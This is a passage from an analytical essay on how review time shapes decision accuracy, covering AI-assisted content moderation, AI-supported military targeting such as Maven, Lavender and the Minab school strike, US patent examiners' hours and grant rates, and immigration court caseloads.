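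Moderation decisions look much less accurate in the appeals data. Users of all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions under the Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. As at Cigna, appealed decisions aren't a typical sample, so the error rate for all decisions is surely lower. The figures also mix decisions by software with decisions by people, so they don't measure hurried human review.

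Most of these figures concern wrongful removals. The best evidence on content that platforms wrongly left up comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. These cases were also disputed, but checking whether a platform's removals were correct would not reveal these mistakes.

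### Fewer moderators, harder cases

Platforms have moved much of this work to AI since 2025. Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Automated systems made 87% of TikTok's video removals worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 97% in the second quarter of 2026. If TikTok counted both figures the same way, the share of removals that needed a person fell by about three-quarters in half a year. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes layoffs at TikTok and Meta moderation operations in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere.

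Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta plans for AI to review more than 90% of some types of content by the end of the year.

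Meta says that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If reviewers are wrong 8% of the time, as the Phoenix score in 2019 suggested, that would bring the error rate down to about 7%. That is an improvement at Meta's scale, and it spares people from seeing a lot of disturbing material. But in the quoted statement, Meta doesn't say how long the reviewers had for each item. AI could beat people who have 20 seconds and still do worse than people who have five minutes. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed.

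The remaining human moderators seem to get harder cases. Meta (2026) plans to keep people for the most complex and serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. According to TechRound, its AI had already begun removing apparently harmless posts from review queues in early 2025. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, cites research showing that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing.

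Whether moderators also get more time depends on how many of them the platform keeps. In a Guardian report quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, one Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Neither Meta's March announcement nor these accounts give a review time, but a hypothetical queue shows how such cuts could affect it.

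Suppose a team reviews 800 easy items at 10 seconds each and 200 hard ones at 60 seconds each, for an average of 20 seconds. AI then takes all the easy items, which removes 80% of the queue but only 40% of the work. Each hard item still gets 60 seconds if the platform cuts the team by 40%, but only 33 if it cuts the team by two-thirds. In the second case, the platform could truthfully report that average review time had risen from 20 seconds to 33, even though reviewers would be spending little more than half as long as before on each hard item.

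## How long does a person have to approve a military target?

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked for bombing, about as long as the Indian moderators had for each post. The US Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, which would give a single commander 3.6 seconds for each. Different people work on a target at different stages, sometimes long before the strike, so neither figure includes all the time spent on it.

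### From nomination to strike

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-based targeting software. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains how people use it. The steps are roughly these:

| Step | Software | People |
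|---|---|---|
| Finding | Labels possible targets in satellite images and drone video | Check the labels |
| Selection | Combines the data on each candidate | Remove unlawful or invalid targets and rank the rest |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the available weapons, for example by distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Strike | Shows the effects on screen | Fire, then assess the damage |

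People can stop a wrong target at any of the first four steps, but they check whether a target is military mainly in the first two. A commander who approves a request probably relies on those earlier checks.

Estimating how many civilians a strike would harm is a separate task. In a published reply to Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), Cox, a former US military lawyer, explains that a formal estimate is required only for strikes planned in advance. Lawyers don't review every target file either. Cox took part in thousands of such reviews, and he says that several times he prevented a strike that would have killed or injured civilians by raising concerns.

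### Twenty seconds per person

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about how the army chose targets in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Software called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak, and that the number changed with the threshold, which officers lowered when they ran short of targets.

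In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior militant before the army could bomb him at home. About two weeks into this war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without looking at the underlying evidence.

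The officers said the only remaining check on an alleged junior militant's identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. An officer could tell this from a voice. B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage".

Listening to a voice might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The check therefore caught none of the wrongly marked men, and it would still have caught none if B. had listened for ten minutes.

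B. also said he checked dozens of people a day. Even sixty checks would have taken only twenty minutes, so the number of targets at this step can't by itself explain why he spent so little time on each. Another officer gave a more direct reason, saying the army didn't want to "invest manpower and time" in a junior militant.

At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked by mistake. The true number could be higher, because lowering the threshold generally adds weaker cases and the sample may have come from a stricter list. It is also unclear how many people on the list the army bombed. The sample gave an average error rate but did not show which people Lavender had wrongly marked. Like Cigna's doctors, the Israeli officers approved cases because they trusted a rule, but nobody could appeal a bombing.

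### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In a statement to the Guardian, they denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people "eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and IDF procedures require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians for each one. Two Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say lawyers and more senior intelligence officers looked at the software's suggestions afterwards. Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes sent suggestions back.

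Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, since the IDF described what its rules require and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. As Elliott notes, the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. B. said a bombing still depended on a check of the expected civilian harm, so his 20 seconds covered only confirming the person's identity.

The two sides do contradict each other on whether the army used AI to identify militants, and the anonymous officers aren't the only evidence that it did. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. He said the army had used software in 2021 that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The footage makes the officers' account of the technology more credible, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a review.

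The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are reasonably good evidence that the practice existed, especially since the conduct they described reflects badly on them. The 20-second figure is less well supported, because it is one officer's estimate of his own speed. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* summarises a Guardian report that contains the same quotations, so the Guardian report probably isn't independent confirmation.

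The testimony can't establish the average review time across the army, how long the practice lasted or how many errors later steps caught. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used its digital tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully check the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

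### A thousand decisions an hour

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 2,000 people supported a targeting cell that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the cell's performance using Maven and roughly 20 people. The corps did so in exercises, where a wrong target harms no one, and the comparison concerns efficiency rather than accuracy.

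Some of the saving came from automating routine data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If those figures were exact, 2,000 people would do as much analysis as 60 people who did nothing else. A cell of 20 would have only a third of that capacity, even if software did all the collecting. The comparison is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not specifically about the 2003 cell.

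Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which includes both choosing and dismissing targets. If $N$ people share the decisions equally, the time available for each is:

$$\frac{3{,}600 \times N}{1{,}000} = 3.6N \text{ person-seconds}$$

One commander who made every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people would have 72 person-seconds per decision, or 36 seconds each if two of them had to look at every target. Two thousand people would have two person-hours per decision. These implied times are all upper limits.

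The time spent on each target could also vary widely around the average. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions dismiss obvious non-targets, such as delivery lorries, and take ten seconds each. A cell of 20 would then have ten and a half minutes of staff time for each of the other 100. Whether 1,000 decisions an hour is reckless therefore depends on how many are easy and whether the analysts correctly identify the easy ones.

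CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate to support this.

### Strike tempo in Iran and Gaza

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the software. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

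The later pace is less certain. A copy of a Wikipedia article on doc.surf attributes 6,000 targets in the first two weeks to the US military. If about 1,000 of those came on the first day, the other thirteen days averaged roughly 385 targets each.

The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone had to review each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many of the targets in a planned campaign are fixed sites, which analysts can examine in advance. If 20 analysts worked eight hours a day for 60 days before the strikes, they could spend 9.6 hours on each of 1,000 targets. In a slow campaign, somebody could still approve each target in seconds.

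Gaza shows how easily the two can be confused. Israel's air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that about ten military lawyers were on targeting duty at a time, and finds it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that pace. But ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, fifty times as long as B. described. That may still be too short for a decision to bomb a building.

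The lawyers may have had more time than that, because the IDF had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Elliott replies that even those targets needed an up-to-date estimate of civilian harm. The 3,600 strikes came before the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list automatically, so their pace can't confirm B.'s figure of 20 seconds.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the Iran campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by early July, but an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that at least one of the missiles was American.

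The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground that had appeared years earlier. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database did not include them, according to Chennamkulath's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). According to The Decoder, an analyst's note about the school wasn't passed on because systems weren't connected.

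A fast campaign can still be careful, mainly because militaries can vet targets in advance. At Minab, however, the vetting was out of date. To judge how well a military has reviewed a target, we need to know how long people spent reviewing it and when they last checked it.

Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select targets on its own and human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). When journalists asked in March whether AI played a role at Minab, US Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

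Even if a person made the final decision, they may have had no way to spot the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated files would have had little reason to doubt the target. Comparing old and new satellite images would have exposed the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

The Pentagon's inquiry may explain more, but it was still unpublished in late October. An investigating officer submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that the causes included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Their account suggests that haste contributed, but doesn't show how much. It isn't publicly known how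 long anyone spent on the school before the strike.

The law of war doesn't set a minimum review time. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but international lawyers generally regard this duty as binding on all states. What is feasible depends on the situation. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide, while planners considering a building can check it weeks in advance.

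Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for the strike on the school in Minab. In a July letter published by his office (2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked why the military had never taken the school off its list of targets, although US intelligence had advised doing so years earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

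In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The mission also rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. That finding is compatible with the database error, since the planners could have aimed at the building believing it was military.

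Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures for rechecking targets before anyone authorises an attack. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now also flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. But it can't correct the official databases, so someone still has to follow up each warning and update the record.

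## Do patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time?

Patent examiners in the United States have an average of about 19 hours per application, more than 3,000 times as long as a moderator in India has for a post. Even so, Frakes and Wasserman found in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that when promotions cut an examiner's hours roughly in half, the share of applications she grants rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. Unlike the figures from Cigna or the Utah courts, this estimate comes from following the same reviewers as their time changed.

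### How the office sets the hours

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. The application describes the invention and lists "claims", which define what the patent would cover. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads the application and searches for "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might show the invention isn't new. The examiner then sends the applicant a decision, and the applicant usually disputes it or narrows the claims. The 19 hours cover all of this, including any interview with the applicant's lawyer, though they may be spread over two or three years.

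The allotment depends on the technology and on the examiner's pay grade, which usually runs from GS-5 for new graduates to GS-14 or GS-15 for senior staff. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists a "position factor" for each grade:

$$\text{hours allotted} = \frac{\text{hours for a GS-12 examiner in that field}}{\text{position factor}}$$

A GS-12 examiner, whose factor is 1.0, gets 31.6 hours for an application about artificial intelligence. A GS-7 examiner, with a factor of 0.7, gets 45.1 hours, and a GS-14 examiner, with a factor of 1.35, gets 23.4. Each promotion cuts the hours by about 10 to 15%.

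These allotments are targets rather than logged times. Examiners earn up to two credits per application and must earn enough credits for the hours they work, so they can spend longer on one application if they save time on another. The office checks their totals every two weeks and at the end of each quarter, which can cause a rush before the deadline. In focus groups for *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, some examiners said they work unpaid hours to keep up, so the true average may exceed the target.

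### Why the default is a grant

American law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent. An examiner who wants to refuse it must find a legal ground and explain it in writing. If she can't, she must grant the patent, which requires almost no explanation. Examiners who lack time should therefore grant too many patents rather than make random errors in both directions. At Cigna, by contrast, a hasty review left a denial in place.

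Some grounds for refusal take longer to establish than others. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers all of it. Showing that it is obvious usually requires combining several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have thought to combine them. If examiners grant more patents because they have less time, obviousness rejections should fall the most.

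### Following examiners through their promotions

Frakes and Wasserman collected all 1.4 million ordinary patent applications filed since March 2001 that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They matched these to staff lists showing the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. Their main analysis uses 1.16 million of the applications.

A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would be misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more generous. The study instead compares each examiner with herself at other grades. In simplified form, its model is:

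$$\text{Grant} = \text{examiner} + \text{year} + \text{grade} + \text{experience} + \text{error}$$

"Grant" is 1 if the examiner granted the patent and 0 if not. The examiner term accounts for her lasting habits, and the year term accounts for changes that affected the whole office. The grade term then shows how much her grant rate changed with promotion. Frakes and Wasserman estimated the model with and without the experience term.

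| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, with experience term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
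| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The paper reports that the grant rate rises by 15 to 28% from GS-7 to GS-14, depending on the model, relative to the average grant rate of 68%. Second-hand accounts sometimes give 20% or 29%. The 20% seems to come from a separate estimate in the paper that the office's overall grant rate would fall by 14 percentage points, or nearly 20%, if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

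The effects of experience and promotion are hard to separate because examiners tend to gain both together. But examiners wait different lengths of time for a promotion, especially from GS-12 upwards, which makes it possible to separate them. A model that already accounts for the examiner and the year also can't estimate a separate effect for every year of experience, because an examiner's experience always equals the current year minus the year she joined. Frakes and Wasserman therefore group experience into two-year blocks, which assumes that an examiner with four years' experience behaves like one with five.

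On that assumption, grant rates rise by seven or eight percentage points in an examiner's first few years and then fall, returning to their starting level after about 14 years. Experience therefore can't explain why senior examiners grant more.

The pattern within each grade is even more persuasive. An examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted and eventually declines while she stays at the same grade. By her ninth year at GS-14, it is more than five percentage points lower than when she arrived. A plausible explanation is that examiners gradually learn to find grounds for refusal faster, and each promotion then reduces the time they have to apply those grounds.

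### Less searching and weaker patents

Examiners also seem to search less after promotion. On average, they supplied 55% of the prior art cited in granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by two points after controlling for examiners' experience. The share is a crude measure of searching, because it leaves out refused applications and promotion changes which applications become patents.

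The evidence on obviousness is stronger. Obviousness made up 45% of the types of rejection examiners used, and its share fell by about five points between GS-7 and GS-14, with or without the experience term. Other kinds of rejection showed no comparable decline.

A higher grant rate isn't necessarily worse, because examiners with plenty of time might be refusing good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices granted patents for 44% of these inventions. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than for those they had granted at GS-7.

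The seven-point drop is an average over all the patents an examiner grants, most of which she would have granted anyway, so the extra patents must be much weaker to lower the average that far. As a rough illustration, suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and both foreign offices accept half of those, or 30. At GS-14 she grants 70, and both offices accept 43%, which is again 30, so none of the ten extra patents would have passed both offices. If her grant rate had instead risen by 19 points, with the same 43% accepted, about four of the 19 extra patents would have passed.

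This calculation assumes that grant rates changed by the same amount for inventions also submitted to foreign patent offices, and those offices make mistakes too. An earlier version of the paper (2014), which used different measures of quality, also found that as examiners' hours fell, the patents they granted were generally less likely to be renewed by their owners or cited in later patents.

### Could promotion change examiners in other ways?

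Promotion cuts examiners' time per application, but it also brings more pay, more independence and perhaps less effort, so Frakes and Wasserman tested several explanations other than time.

Senior examiners do not appear to get easier applications. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random. If senior examiners were getting easier ones, other features of their caseload would probably change too. But the share of applications previously filed in Europe or Japan did not change meaningfully with grade, and the share from large companies was flat from GS-11 upwards. Grant rates rose with grade in all 37 technical fields, although in a few they dipped after the earliest promotion.

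The evidence does not suggest that the patent office promotes examiners for granting more patents, or that examiners grant more to win promotion. Those promoted fastest had lower grant rates, and grant rates did not climb steadily before each promotion, as they would have if the office waited for examiners to become more generous. The model also controls for any lasting differences between examiners.

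Examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in the time they have to review each application. At GS-14, these raises can add almost $19,000 to a salary of about $129,000. Grant rates tend to fall over an examiner's years within a grade.

**Less supervision** is the most serious alternative explanation. Examiners gain the right to sign some of their own decisions partway through GS-13 and all of them at GS-14. Grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which don't change the formal rules on supervision, but supervisors may informally relax as an examiner becomes more senior. Frakes and Wasserman reply that a slacking examiner would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. I don't find this convincing, since someone avoiding work would probably drop the most laborious task first. Their better reply is that grant rates fall again after each promotion. For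 supervision to explain that, supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten again.

Lack of time therefore seems the most likely explanation for much of the increase, though the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so the estimates for the lowest grades depend on an unusual group. From GS-12 to GS-14, where the effects of promotion and experience are easier to separate, hours fall by 26% and grant rates rise by five to seven percentage points.

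### Is a light examination good enough?

Even if giving examiners more time would prevent bad patents, it might not be worth the money. *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) argued that the office is right not to look too closely, because most patents never matter. Lemley estimated that at most 2% ever lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Owners let nearly two-thirds expire early by not paying renewal fees. Lawyers and technical experts can spend hundreds or thousands of hours on a patent's validity in court, so Lemley thought society should save detailed review for those few cases.

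Lemley acknowledged that his figures were rough. He guessed that about 5% of patents are either litigated or licensed for royalties, and said it troubled him to rely on an estimate for such an important number.

As with appeals at Cigna, though, court review helps only if someone challenges the decision. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), argue that patent owners often have much more reason to fight than their challengers. A company that gets a patent struck down pays its own legal bill, while its competitors benefit for free. Buying a licence may be cheaper, even if the patent is invalid.

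In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman used data on 3.9 million applications to redo Lemley's calculation of what would happen if the office doubled every examiner's hours. Lemley had assumed that this would reduce both the number of patents and litigation costs by 10%. Frakes and Wasserman estimated reductions of 27% and 44%, respectively. The grant rate would fall by a predicted 19 percentage points, which would mean about 80,000 fewer patents a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

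Most of this prediction stays within the range of hours that examiners have had. GS-14 examiners handled 59% of applications, and doubling their hours would give them roughly what they had at GS-7. For junior examiners, the prediction goes beyond the data. In their earlier paper, Frakes and Wasserman put the effect of doubling hours at between 9 and 24 points.

Frakes and Wasserman give these yearly costs and savings:

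| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra staff costs | −$660 million |
| Less litigation in court | +$491 million |
| Fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board | +$112 million |
| Lower lawyers' fees during examination | +$301 million |
| Net benefit | +$244 million |

The result depends on the saving in lawyers' fees. Without it, the benefits come to $603 million, $57 million less than the cost. Frakes and Wasserman expect fees to fall because examiners with more time need fewer rounds of correspondence. Lemley, by contrast, had assumed that closer examination would double what applicants pay their lawyers.

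Staff costs are less of a problem for their conclusion. The $660 million estimate is based on each examiner costing 2.04 times her salary, including benefits, space and management. The article's online appendix also uses a factor of 2.5, which would raise the cost to about $810 million, still below the $904 million in total savings.

The table also leaves out the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices and blocking later inventions, which could be larger than the legal costs. I think Frakes and Wasserman have the better case overall, mainly because of these unmeasured harms. Their case also depends on the extra patents being bad. IPWatchdog objects to that premise and says it has damaged the American patent system. If many of the 80,000 lost patents were for valid inventions, their inventors would suffer a loss that the table doesn't show. The comparison with Europe and Japan suggests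 that most would not be valid, but it isn't conclusive.

Doubling every examiner's time per application would require 7.7 million more hours of examination a year, and without new staff the backlog would grow. Frakes and Wasserman proposed a more targeted reform in a plan published by The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group. It would give the most extra time to senior examiners, whose hours the current system cuts the most.

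### More time in 2019, higher targets in 2025

In 2019 the USPTO began giving examiners more time, an average increase of about 9%. The office reports that its auditors found 2,708 legally defective decisions by examiners in the 2020 financial year and 1,984 in 2023, a fall of 27%. This fits the earlier findings, but other changes in those years could also explain it. GAO concluded that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time.

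Many examiners still felt short of time. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, and examiners in most groups said they often didn't finish a thorough search. One said, "Asking for additional time in my art unit is a cardinal sin." Officials replied that extra time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with quality. Applicants are poor judges of this problem, because those who get a patent too easily have little reason to complain.

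The office's own audits suggest that errors are common. In the 2023 financial year, 84% of patents met all four main legal requirements. At that rate, about 58,000 of the 365,000 patents the office granted in 2024 would have failed at least one.

Examiners' individual quality scores are much less informative. Each quarter, supervisors reviewed at least two of an examiner's decisions, about 6% of her output, and didn't have to choose them at random. The office calculated her error rate by dividing the number of reviewed decisions with a clear error by the number of all decisions she had issued, reviewed or not. An examiner with a clear error in every reviewed decision could therefore have an error rate of about 6%, which GAO found was low enough to pass.

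In October 2025 the USPTO raised the production standard for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100% of an examiner's target. An examiner who had been meeting exactly 95% of her target now has 5% less time per application. If the relationship Frakes and Wasserman found between review time and grant rates still holds, that would raise her grant rate by about one percentage point. The new standard doesn't require any change from examiners who already met their full target. The office also raised the position factor for GS-15 examiners from 1.35 to 1.45, which cuts their hours per application by about 7%.

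Supervisors must now review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, and they check the main claims in every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out. These checks could catch some of the errors that haste causes, but they also give supervisors a large volume of decisions to review.

The new plan also gives examiners less extra time to read the prior art that applicants submit, but this may do little harm. In a small USPTO trial, examiners made a decision before reading this material, and in preliminary results about 93% of them did not change their decision after reading it. Examiners' time is probably better spent searching for prior art than reading what applicants submit.

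Some examiners were less optimistic about the new targets and expected quality to slip (Robertson, 2025). The plan was still in force in June 2026, when the lawyers Datta and Shinbashi (2026) described its effects on applicants.

AI search tools could give examiners back some of the lost time. The office's software can suggest documents that resemble an application or a piece of prior art, and by September 2023 examiners had run more than 1.3 million searches with these features. But in surveys that year, examiners said the available AI tools slowed their work and weren't yet useful. GAO found that the office counted how often examiners used the tools but had not tested whether the tools found better prior art. The tools have probably improved since then, and in April 2026 the office's director said the office was "steadily releasing robust AI tools".

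That month, USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first decisions than the office had received new applications so far that financial year. Less thorough examination would also shrink the backlog, so this isn't evidence about quality. A separate USPTO initiative directs extra quality checks to the areas of examination whose statistics deviate most from the norm. These checks may find examiners who grant far more patents than their colleagues, but they are unlikely to reveal that examiners grant too many if they all do so.

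## What happens to rulings when immigration courts and asylum offices must decide faster?

American immigration judges completed nearly 974,000 cases in the financial year that ended in September 2026, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts. EOIR had nearly 700 judges in May, so each had about 80 minutes per case on average, compared with a patent examiner's 19 hours. Patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time, but hurried immigration judges probably order more deportations. The likely reason is that people short of time tend to choose the outcome that takes less work to justify, which is a grant for patent examiners and deportation for immigration judges.

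### The 700-case quota

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person qualifies for asylum, which protects people who fear persecution at home. The judges work for the Justice Department, which can therefore set their workload. In March 2018 the department announced that judges would need to complete at least 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. They also had to meet at least half of six deadlines and keep their "remand rate" (how often higher authorities sent cases back to them) below 15%.

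Breisblatt (2018) calculated in *Immigration Judge Quotas Could Result in Assembly Line Justice* that the quota amounts to about three cases per working day. A judge who works 230 eight-hour days a year has at most 2 hours and 38 minutes per case to read the evidence, hold every hearing and reach a decision.

The department withdrew the quota in October 2021. In *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, EOIR's acting director, Owen (2025), set new targets for whole courts and wrote that EOIR was not bringing back targets for individual judges "at the present time". She added that judges could easily complete 700 cases, since they had averaged 958 in the 2024 financial year. The Department of Justice reports that output per judge rose by 31% in 2025.

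| | Cases per judge per year | Implied time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 quota | 700 | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| Actual, 2024 | 958 | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Actual, 2025 | About 1,260 | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Actual, 2026 | About 1,390 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The quota no longer applies, but the average judge now completes about twice as many cases as the quota required. This 2026 average is rough because the number of judges changed during the year. Some judges have worked even faster. A former judge wrote in the Center for Immigration Studies' *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring* that he had heard more than 1,500 cases a year, although when he started he handled about half as many as his experienced colleagues. EOIR hired over 300 permanent judges in 2026, so experienced judges may be completing more cases than the average suggests.

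Owen's figures show that judges can complete 700 cases, but don't measure whether the decisions are correct. Caseloads also vary too much for one quota to suit every judge. *Immigration Judges Quotas and Deadlines Data Analysis FY 2019*, by the judges' union NAIJ, reports that individual totals ranged from 36 to 2,087 that year and that 63% of judges missed the quota.

One of the new court targets looks especially hard to meet. Courts should finish 95% of "merits" hearings, in which the judge examines the claim itself, on the first scheduled date. The 2018 plan set the same target for individual judges, and only six of 380 met it in 2019. Courts should also complete 95% of cases within a year if the person isn't in detention. This target covers only new, reopened or returned cases, so a court could meet it by letting older ones wait. That weakens the argument by the immigration lawyers' association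 AILA that the target is mathematically impossible because pending cases had already waited an average of 636 days.

The limit on remands was meant to protect quality, and 83% of judges met it in 2019. But careless rulings raise a judge's remand rate only if people appeal and someone reads their appeals carefully. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found that judges who ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues were no more likely to be reversed. He told Stanford University (2015) that harsh judges also rule faster, which leaves people less time to find a lawyer and appeal.

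### Hearings that last five minutes

The 80-minute average combines very short cases with long ones. Judges decided just over 14,000 asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). That is about one-sixth of the cases they completed in an average month. If the other five-sixths took 15 minutes each, an 80-minute average would leave a judge nearly seven hours for each asylum case.

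Many of the short cases pass through brief preliminary sessions called "master" hearings. Courts call a session "mega" when one judge has more than 50 cases in a day. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) reports that courts held more than 1,300 mega sessions in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. On one day in Harlingen, Texas, a judge had about 90 cases and spent less than five minutes on most of them.

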